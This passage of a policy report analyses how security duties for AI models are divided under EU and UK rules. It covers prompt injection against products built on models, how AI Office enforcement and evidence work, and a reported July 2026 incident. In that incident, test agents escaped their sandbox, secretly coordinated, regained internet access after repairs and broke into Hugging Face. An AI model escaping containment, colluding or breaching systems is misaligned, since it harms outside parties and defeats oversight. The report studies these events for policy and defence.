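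Each firm would see only part of the attack. The provider handles requests from all 2,000 products, so it could notice the same odd phrasing in many of them on one afternoon, which no single builder could. But it can't easily tell which parts of a request came from the user and which from a stranger unless the builder marks them, and it may have promised not to read its customers' data. It would be sensible for the builder to label outside text and for the provider to warn all its customers when it sees a pattern.

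Reporting a flaw also becomes harder when two companies are involved. Aim Security had only one to contact. The builder may blame the model while the provider blames the product's design, and the researcher can spend weeks being sent back and forth. The two firms can prevent this by agreeing in advance that whichever receives a report will start investigating and tell the other within, say, two working days.

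The builder's customers will usually seek compensation from the builder, since they have no contract with the provider. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to roughly the fees a customer has paid. If the small firm pays €20,000 a year for the API and an attack costs its customers €2 million, the provider would bear at most 1% of the loss under a limit of one year's fees.

### What EU law gives application builders

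According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must give developers who build on their models up-to-date information that allows "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and helps them meet their own legal duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) reports that providers that signed the Code's transparency chapter promise to supply this information within 14 days, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay.

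The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, number of parameters, licence, maximum input length, and the type and origin of its training data. The recruitment firm could therefore find out how long a CV the model can read, but Annex XII doesn't list how often the model follows an instruction hidden in one. The firm could argue that this rate is a "limitation", and the provider could reply that it is confidential because Article 53 protects trade secrets.

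Article 25 does more for builders of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments, included on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, strengthened it in two places.

The first change helps a firm that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general office chatbot as a tool for sorting job applicants. The chatbot's maker must then tell the firm about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. The maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough to specify this, so the firm should read them before it starts.

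Under the other change, anyone who supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider, covering the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The original version listed systems, tools, services, components and processes but not models, so a model provider could argue that it was exempt. The change followed pressure from the European Parliament. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that officials there provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable. The AI Office may publish standard contract terms, but using them would be voluntary.

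The recruitment firm could use such an agreement to ask for injection rates, because it has to show that its own system is secure. The advertising company couldn't, because its tool isn't high-risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act mostly imposes duties on builders. A manufacturer must choose components with due care. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and address the problem in its own product. A builder that finds a vulnerability in a model would therefore have to tell the provider, if the model counts as a component. The regulation gives builders good reason to question their suppliers, but it does not give them a general right to answers.

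A builder that thinks its supplier has breached Articles 53 to 55 can complain to the AI Office through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The builder emails a signed form with its reasons and preferably evidence. The channel does not cover a refusal to cooperate under Article 25.

The Commission's page lists "an adequate level of cybersecurity" among the duties of all general-purpose model providers. This looks like a mistake, because Article 55 imposes that duty only on providers of systemic-risk models. If a firm built on the 70-billion-parameter model and complained about the model's security, the complaint would probably fail.

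Complaining also carries a commercial risk. The channel isn't anonymous, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the supplier can read the file when it exercises its right to defend itself. A small builder would be accusing a company it depends on every day, and that company may be able to end its contract. The firms that most need the channel may be the least willing to use it, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that providers are complying.

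### What builders still don't get

The UK code and the EU AI Act give builders different things. The voluntary UK code uses "shall" for its stricter provisions and "should" for its recommendations.

| What a builder needs | EU AI Act | UK code |
|---|---|---|
| Results of security tests | The provider must record evaluation results for the authorities, but has no general duty to give them to builders | Developers should share them |
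| Notice of model changes | Documentation must stay up to date, but no advance notice | Developers shall announce security updates, and should offer previews of model changes |
| Weaknesses with no fix | Covered only by the general word "limitations", except in some high-risk cases | Developers shall disclose them |
| News of serious incidents | No duty to tell builders if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold | Developers should help users during and after an incident |
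| A secure model to build on | Only from providers of systemic-risk models | Developers shall put "proportionate protections" on confidential weights |

The gap on test results would be easy to close, because providers already have to describe their testing and its results in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office. The office has a stronger claim to this information than the hospital that relies on the model, even though the office may never ask for it. Publishing every successful attack would help criminals, but a provider could give customers the success rates and the number of attempts without the attacks themselves.

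An unannounced change to a model can make a builder's security test results out of date. Suppose the email assistant's builder tests it in March and finds that one in 10,000 planted instructions succeeds. At 1,000 attempts a year, the builder expects one successful attack every ten years. In April the provider releases a faster version under the same name, and the success rate rises to one in 1,000. The builder now faces about one successful attack a year, while its test report still lists the March rate.

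According to AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. They should also help the organisations running their models to prepare for changes, for example with "beta-testing and versioned APIs". A versioned API lets a builder stay on the model it tested until it has tested the next one. But the provider then has to run several versions at once, perhaps including one with a known flaw, so it needs to set a date for switching off old versions.

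The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) sees potential gaps in how incidents are handled for systems built on models below the systemic-risk threshold and for uses that are not high-risk. Providers of models below the threshold have no duty to monitor them after release, and neither they nor the companies building on their models have to tell each other about serious incidents. CERRE suggests that lawmakers may have wanted to keep the burden low and leave responsibility with whoever has better information. But after an incident each side usually has only part of the information, as with Copilot-style products and the models they run on.

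Even regulators can learn of security incidents late. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, as 高 recounts.

The recruitment firm will have to secure its whole hiring system even if the provider of the model inside it has no security duty. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report on the draft Act by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), concluded that a system with a weak model can comply if measures elsewhere in the system reduce the risk enough. It added that this may be impossible for some high-risk systems that use new AI techniques. A builder who cannot reduce the risk enough cannot lawfully sell the product.

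### Roles in the UK code and in cloud computing

In its code, the UK government assigns duties to named roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators embed or deploy one in their own infrastructure. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data a system uses. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.

The code classes both model providers and application builders as Developers, so its roles don't separate them. The small email-assistant firm is probably a System Operator too. Eleven of the code's 13 principles list both Developers and System Operators as mainly responsible, so when two firms share a product, each could assume that the other is responsible for making it withstand attacks. The code is clearer about what the parties owe each other than about which one should lead.

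The Data Custodian is a useful addition with no direct counterpart in the AI Act. In the hospital, the people who control patient records may work in a different department from those who bought the triage system. Under the code, these custodians should make sure the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data. For EchoLeak, the custodian would have been whoever decided which files each employee could open.

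Cloud companies have published simpler divisions for years. Amazon takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, its machines and the software that divides those machines among customers. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning their data, programs and access settings. The division depends on the service, so a customer that rents a bare server installs its own updates, while a customer that rents finished email software has the supplier install them.

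Dividing duties between the provider and the builder would suit several of the threats in the table. A builder that calls a model over an API can leave the provider to protect the weights and servers, but one that downloads the weights has to secure its own machines. A one-page summary of who is responsible for what would help small firms a good deal.

The scheme works less well for the model's behaviour. If a cloud customer chooses a weak password, Amazon's servers still work as designed. In a language model, the provider's training, the builder's instructions and text from outsiders all affect the same answer, so no technical boundary separates one party's work from another's. A model update can also change the behaviour of every product built on it, whereas an update to a rented server rarely changes what a customer's program does.

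### Who should carry most of the burden

In 2023, Parliament favored assigning security duties to the model provider, because application builders had neither control over a model's development nor much bargaining power. The earlier example supports this, since a single improvement by the provider protects 2,000 products and only the provider can inspect the original training data. Many builders are also too small to employ anyone who could test a model properly.

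Opponents reply that a provider doesn't know what its customers will do with the model. If the law made the provider responsible for every use, it might test every model as if a hospital would use it, which would make advertising tools needlessly expensive. It might also avoid the responsibility by forbidding sensitive uses altogether, as Article 25 already allows through its exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses.

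France, Germany and Italy took nearly the opposite view in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risks come from applications of AI rather than from the technology itself. They wanted binding rules for applications but only a compulsory code of conduct for foundation models. The code would require developers to publish fact sheets, and there would be no penalties at first for breaking it.

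Their argument is strong for prompt injection and permissions, where the same model can be good enough for one product and dangerous in another. It fails for theft, because a criminal who steals a model's weights needs no application, so a law about applications would leave nobody responsible for guarding the weights. It is also weak for poisoned training data, because every application builder would have to look for a back door in a model whose training data it has never seen.

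A third approach is to let the firms decide by contract, since they know their product far better than any legislator and can change a contract in weeks. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that when a customer fine-tunes a model, it "is not always clear" whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and it outlines contract terms to deal with this. Article 25 also relies on contracts, requiring a written agreement but leaving most of its contents to the parties.

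For security, a useful contract would include:

- the success rate of each kind of attack, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place
- a period of notice before any change to the model, and a period in which the old version stays available
- a named contact for reported flaws, with a deadline for replying
- the logs each side keeps, and how quickly it must share them after an attack
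- each side's share of the losses

The main weakness of this approach is unequal bargaining power. A bank with a large budget might get all five terms, while the 30-person firm has to accept whatever terms the provider publishes. The patient who waits too long because of a planted instruction is not a party to the contract. The two firms can agree on which of them pays, but their contract generally can't release either from its duties under the Act.

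None of the three approaches fits every threat, but the table of threats suggests where to use each. The law should require the provider to do what only it can do, such as guarding the weights, checking the original data, disclosing test results and announcing changes. The builder should be responsible for duties that depend on the product, such as limiting its permissions, and these duties should be stricter for the hospital than for the advertising company. Contracts can then settle deadlines, contacts and payments. The final Act follows this pattern in part, but it requires little of providers below the systemic-risk threshold and mostly omits disclosure of test results and changes.

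### Open-weight models

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can't take the model back, ban an attacker or see how people use the copies. Teichmann argues that responsibility should follow control, so the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. The AI Act partly follows this principle: providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation in Annex XII, unless the model poses systemic risk.

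A provider that releases a model's weights can't monitor the copies because it no longer controls them, but it should still disclose the model's weaknesses. Its duties make most sense before publication, while it has full control of the model. Even after release, it may still be the only party that knows what was in the training data. It can test the model without safeguards, since anyone can remove them, and publish the results and known failure modes with the weights. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the genuine files.

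The exemption in Article 53 works against this. The medical-software maker would be entitled to documentation for a closed model but not for a free and open-source one below the threshold, even though it will get less help with the open-source one later. Providers of open-source models often publish much of this information anyway, but the maker can't require them to.

Article 25 seems to conflict with this. It requires a written agreement with suppliers, and exempts those that supply free and open-source components but not those that supply general-purpose models. If the maker builds a high-risk device on a downloaded model, it apparently needs an agreement with a provider that may not know the maker exists. It is unclear whether a standard licence would be enough, since most licences permit use of a model without promising technical help.

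After release, several duties change hands:

| Threat | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Theft of the original no longer matters; builders guard their own fine-tuned versions |
| Poisoned training data | The provider can publish a clean version but can't replace existing copies |
| Prompt injection | The builder can fine-tune the model to resist, and can't expect the provider to watch for attacks |
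| Leaked user data | Requests need not leave the builder's or deployer's own machines |
| Unsafe model update | Nobody can change the model without the builder's knowledge, but repairs don't arrive automatically either |

Some of these changes favour the builder. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to trust an outside company with its patients' symptoms, and the model it tested in March will be the same in April.

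Getting builders to adopt repairs is the main difficulty. Suppose 2,000 builders use a model in which the provider finds a back door. The provider publishes a corrected version, and each month a fifth of the builders still using the old one switch. After six months, about 524 builders (0.8^6 = 26%) would still be using the flawed version. The provider can't warn them all because it doesn't know who they are. A mailing list for security notices would reach the builders that signed up, and the provider could make signing up part of the download.

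Many builders use open models through a third-party hosting company that runs the weights for them. The host can replace a flawed version for all its customers at once and tell them why, keep logs, and block abusive accounts. Paying a host could give a small firm without its own security staff much of the protection it would get from a closed model's provider, as long as the contract makes the host responsible for watching for new flaws.

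## Checking whether the required level has been reached

Regulators, auditors and customers, such as a hospital buying a triage system, rarely see a provider's security directly, so they have to judge from documents and test results whether it would stop a thief. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the fullest set of documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand more.

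### The provider's own account

A signatory to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a systemic-risk model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure, and how the measures meet the goal. The signatory can redact passages only where a national security law requires it.

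A reviewer can start with the provider's security goal, because the Code's glossary makes Measure 6.1 stricter than it looks. Every goal must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure. This is almost exactly RAND's OC3 without the insider. So although the final Code no longer names SL3 as a minimum, every goal must still cover the outside attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. The glossary also counts senior managers, AI models and accidental leaks among "insider threats". The AI Office can therefore reject a goal that covers only lone hackers, or only human insiders, without disputing the provider's risk assessment.

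Measure 7.2 requires the provider to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its defences assume no free model can find unknown flaws in its login software. If such a model is released, the report is clearly out of date.

The main weakness of a Model Report is that the provider writes it. A report can describe a sandbox accurately and still be wrong about whether a model can get out. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) adds that the Code asks providers for justifications but lets them decide what counts as an adequate one. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where providers make judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, so that outsiders can compare them. This would also help with security, since two providers could both report that hired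 testers failed to break in, even if one gave its testers ten times as long.

A reviewer who wants more detail about security measures should ask early, because the Code lets providers wait for a request before compiling it. Until then, they only have to keep track of their security processes and key decisions. For safety measures, such as refusals, providers must keep a detailed description ready for the AI Office.

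### Tests and certificates

Appendix 4.5 of the Code lists ways for a provider to check that its measures work. Besides the tests in the table, it requires a secure channel for outsiders to report flaws, software that detects intruders, and a team to respond to alerts.

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The provider has named its attackers and planned how to stop them | Whether the plan works |
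| Independent security review | Outsiders found sensible controls in place | Anything outside the agreed scope, or changed since |
| Red-team exercise | Skilled testers failed under the rules and in the time they had | Attackers with more time, or who use bribes and threats |
| Bug bounty | Public-facing systems have few easy flaws | Internal systems, and flaws that sell for more elsewhere |
| Staff integrity test | Most employees refuse or report a suspicious approach | The employee who wouldn't |
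| Certificate | The company manages security in an orderly way | Whether it can stop the attackers in its Security Goal |

The Code requires independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the provider judges for itself. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Reviewers under the Code must not depend on the provider financially, which is easier for a firm with hundreds of clients than for one that depends on a single AI company for its income. The provider includes available reviews in the Model Report only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so the AI Office should ask whether there are others it hasn't seen.

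Red-team exercises give the most direct evidence, because the testers attempt what a thief would attempt. But a few failures don't rule out much. If testers make five independent attempts and all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

The testers may also be weaker than the attackers described in the Security Goal. Three testers working for four weeks put in about 3 person-months, compared with roughly 40 for the goal's ten professionals. A provider can make up part of the difference by giving the testers a staff laptop and a password, which a patient attacker would probably obtain eventually. A reviewer should ask how long the testers had, what access they started with and what they were not allowed to do.

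A reviewer can often learn more from a test in which the testers break in than from one in which they fail. A successful break-in shows which layer failed and how long the security team took to notice, and a second attempt shows whether the repair worked. If a provider's testers never succeed, they may be poorly suited to the job.

Under the Code, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers only public-facing systems, so it would probably cover the login page but not the storage that holds the weights. A year without reports could mean that the software is secure or that the rewards are too low.

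In a staff integrity test, someone might pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for internal files. Even if 39 of the 40 people with access to the weights report the approach, a real spy would need to recruit only the one who didn't. Frequent tests can also backfire if employees assume that all odd messages are tests and stop reporting them.

### Why a clean record proves little

A provider may point out that it knows of no theft of its weights. The value of this evidence depends on how likely the provider is to notice a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that someone copied the weights last year, and that the provider would notice one theft in five. By Bayes' rule, the chance of theft given that the provider has noticed nothing is:

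(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2%

The clean record has barely changed the reviewer's estimate. If the provider would notice nine thefts in ten, the same record means much more:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

The provider can measure its detection rate by staging thefts. A trusted employee copies a dummy file the size of the model, at a time the security team doesn't expect. If the team catches 18 of 20 attempts, the measured rate is 90%, although with so few attempts the true rate could be as low as 68%. Even at 68%, a clean record would reduce the reviewer's suspicion from 10% to about 3%. The measured rate applies only to the methods the provider staged, and a real thief may use another.

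### How much to publish

Customers and researchers can't assess this evidence unless the provider publishes it, but publishing all of it would help thieves. In the earlier example, a provider limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second and took 24 hours to notice anything unusual. A thief who knew both figures could plan a slower theft from several data centres. A red-team report listing unfixed flaws would be even more useful to the thief.

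The Code requires providers to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets. A careful provider's summary may look much the same as a careless provider's. Providers could publish more details without helping attackers much, such as their Security Goal, the names of their reviewers, the length of each red-team exercise, and the share of serious flaws they fixed within 30 days.

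Giving the full evidence only to the AI Office avoids most of this problem but makes the office a target. Anyone who broke into its files could learn how every signatory defends its models. The Code mentions a secure channel for sending the reports, which need equally good protection in storage.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. As Martino Lena summarises, Article 91 lets it demand documents, Article 92 lets it run its own evaluations, and Article 93 lets it request corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be liable for refusing an information request even if its security is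 good.

Such a fine changes a provider's behaviour only if the provider thinks it is likely enough. If the provider in the earlier theft example has a turnover of €20 billion, its maximum fine is €600 million. Raising its security to the level that is best for society would leave it about €257 million worse off, so the fine is a strong enough incentive only if the provider sees at least a 43% chance of having to pay the maximum. Losing access to the EU market could cost far more, so that threat might work at a lower probability.

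The AI Office has few staff to make such threats credible. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If half worked only on security and the office supervised ten providers, each provider would get fewer than two people. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could disclose what Model Reports leave out.

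The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the main issue was how the companies reduce risks, to prevent people or AI from stealing the model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests also covered outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, which the company can be fined for ignoring.

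dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

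By 6 December, the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 55 or said what level of security it considers adequate.

Some people want the AI Office to rely less on what providers tell it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and other supporters of an open letter described by Uuk argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. A team could see things that don't appear in documents, such as a manager approving every request for access to the weights within seconds. But the provider would have to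 guard against the team's members as it would against anyone else with inside access, and a team that spends years in one company may come to share its outlook.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models escaped while looking for answers to the test. They reached the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets.

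No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model, also took part. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), there were roughly 700 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they found a way to communicate and divided up the work. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and high-level access to some of its servers. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

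| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such access in late May |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an incident and begins repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access by another route |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
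| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

On 18 July, OpenAI could honestly have told a regulator that it knew of no attack by its models on another company. The alert came 54 days after the first unapproved internet access. Some employees had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know what those signs meant. An auditor who asked only the security leaders would have missed them too.

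Tests of OpenAI's public products would also have given a misleading picture. An OpenAI technical report found that the safeguards in those products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. However, OpenAI wasn't using these safeguards in the tests, where the models were most dangerous.

Outsiders examined the incident afterwards. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ, they spent six days on site at OpenAI. Their investigation is much better evidence than a company's own summary, but it covered how the agents behaved, not whether a thief could have taken OpenAI's weights. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check OpenAI's account of the intrusion itself. OpenAI chose to admit these reviewers, and a less willing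 company could have kept them out unless a regulator intervened.

OpenAI responded by isolating tests more strictly, restricting internet access, tightening access to weights and monitoring the models' reasoning more closely. It also locked away the research model and delayed some training runs.

Constantin reports comparable cases at Anthropic that summer, in which one of its recent models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Similar failures at two leading companies in one summer suggest that the problem goes beyond one badly configured test environment.

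### Protecting the model, or protecting others from it

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers such escapes. Part of the dispute is about what the cybersecurity duty protects.

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity protection "for" the model and its physical infrastructure. On a narrow reading, OpenAI did not breach this duty by letting its models attack Hugging Face, because nobody stole the models and Hugging Face's servers are not part of their infrastructure. Harm to others falls under Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the cybersecurity duty covered every harm a model can do, Article 55(1)(b) would add little.

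Supporters of a broader reading can point to the Code, which treats a hostile model as an insider threat and lists sandboxes among its security measures. A sandbox that keeps a model from reaching the stored weights also keeps it from reaching other companies' systems. Virkkunen's remark about AI stealing a model suggests that the Commission sees at least part of this as a security matter. Recital 115 also lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats to models.

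The narrow reading fits the text better for the damage to Hugging Face. But the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and a human intruder might have been able to use the same weaknesses. On either reading, that break-in is evidence about how well OpenAI protects its own infrastructure. The AI Office could therefore examine it under point (d) and the attack on Hugging Face under point (b).

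This would still leave a gap for smaller attacks. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, so a model that escaped and broke into a single small firm might not breach point (b). On the narrow reading, it would not breach point (d) either. The firm would have to rely on other legal remedies, such as a claim for damages.

### Models still under test

The other part of the dispute is about timing. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market, so lawyers see testing as outside the Act's reach, Constantin reports. The facts of July support them well, because OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype "never intended for public release" (OpenAI (2026), in an update to its first disclosure). There is also a practical argument for the exclusion, since society benefits when companies look for dangerous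 abilities before release, and they might look less hard, or report less, if every accident in testing could lead to a fine.

Those who think the Act applies have several replies. Article 55(1)(b) refers to risks from the "development" of models. The Code covers the entire lifecycle, including work before release, and cites the Act's recitals for this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was apparently already on the market, so the exclusion would not cover tests on it. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not fit that definition.

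The case for exclusion seems strong for the prototype but weak for Sol. The texts are consistent if the duties begin when a model goes on the market and then cover its further development. On that reading, a model that a company only ever used internally would stay outside the duties, however capable it was. Signatories have promised more than this, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act, so the AI Office probably couldn't fine a company for breaking a promise about a model the Act doesn't cover.

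That result would be hard to defend as policy. Companies turn safeguards off during tests, so the law would not apply when an escape could do the most damage. The argument about discouraging tests better supports lenient treatment of companies that report accidents promptly than the absence of any duty to contain a model. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

### Reporting an incident

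When a provider that signed the Code learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it must send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed number of days, which depends on the harm.

| Harm the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
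| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply if the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the incident. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep the records for at least five years. The Cyber Resilience Act and New York's law set shorter deadlines, which run separately where they apply.

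The time limit starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that detects incidents late can report late without breaking the rule. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July. The early signs in May would not have started the time limit, since the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. In another case, a junior engineer might recognise an attack weeks before the security team does, and the Code doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the company's.

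OpenAI reported the July incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be, partly because the Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, but a provider that hasn't signed it could argue that a break-in with little measurable damage isn't a serious incident.

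### Revising the level

A provider has reason to reconsider how much protection is enough after an incident, when the theft or leak of its model would do more harm than before, or when researchers publish an attack that defeats an existing control. The Code requires a provider to reassess its safety and security framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A near miss can be such a reason, so a provider shouldn't wait until someone is harmed to reassess.

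The Code doesn't set out the steps for revising the level of protection, but the following order would fit its rules:

1. **Contain the problem and start the record.** Stop the affected tests or services, preserve the logs, and write down when each person first noticed something. The reporting deadlines may already be running.
2. **Find out what failed.** If the attacker was one the Security Goal already covered, the controls were too weak for the goal. If the attacker was stronger, the goal itself may be too low.
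3. **Estimate the risk again.** Include what the model can now do, the best hacking tools anyone can download, and the harm to other people.
4. **Reconsider the measures left out.** A measure that once cost grossly more than it was worth may now be justified.
5. **Test the new controls before resuming.** Repeat the attack that worked, then let testers look for other routes.
6. **Update the documents.** Send the revised Model Report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, and warn application builders about anything they need to change.

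After a new attack method is discovered, the provider may be able to skip the first step but should complete the others. Suppose researchers publish a way to read weights from the protected memory of a chip that the provider uses. Nobody has stolen anything, so no incident deadline applies, and the Code says only that the provider should update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". The provider could set its own limit in advance, such as 30 days, and let the AI Office hold it to that limit.

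The timing is stricter when the provider makes a model more capable through further training or new tools. It must then finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

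The fourth step can be worked through with the earlier theft example. Under the rule of gross disproportion, with a factor of ten, the provider spent €990 million and reduced the chance of theft to 0.2%. Suppose an incident shows that an attempt against its original defences would have succeeded two times in five, instead of one in five:

- 10 × vLα = 10 × 0.4 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^-7 = 20,000
- z = (√20,000 − 1) / 10^-7 = €1.4 billion
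- chance of theft = 0.4 / √20,000 = 0.28%

The provider has to spend over €400 million more, yet the remaining chance of theft is higher than it previously believed. Weighing costs against benefits can therefore lead a provider to accept more risk after bad news. A regulator that finds 0.28% too high would need to set a separate limit on the remaining risk.

The fifth step is the easiest to rush because delay holds up research. When OpenAI resumed its tests after the early July repairs, its agents soon found another way out.
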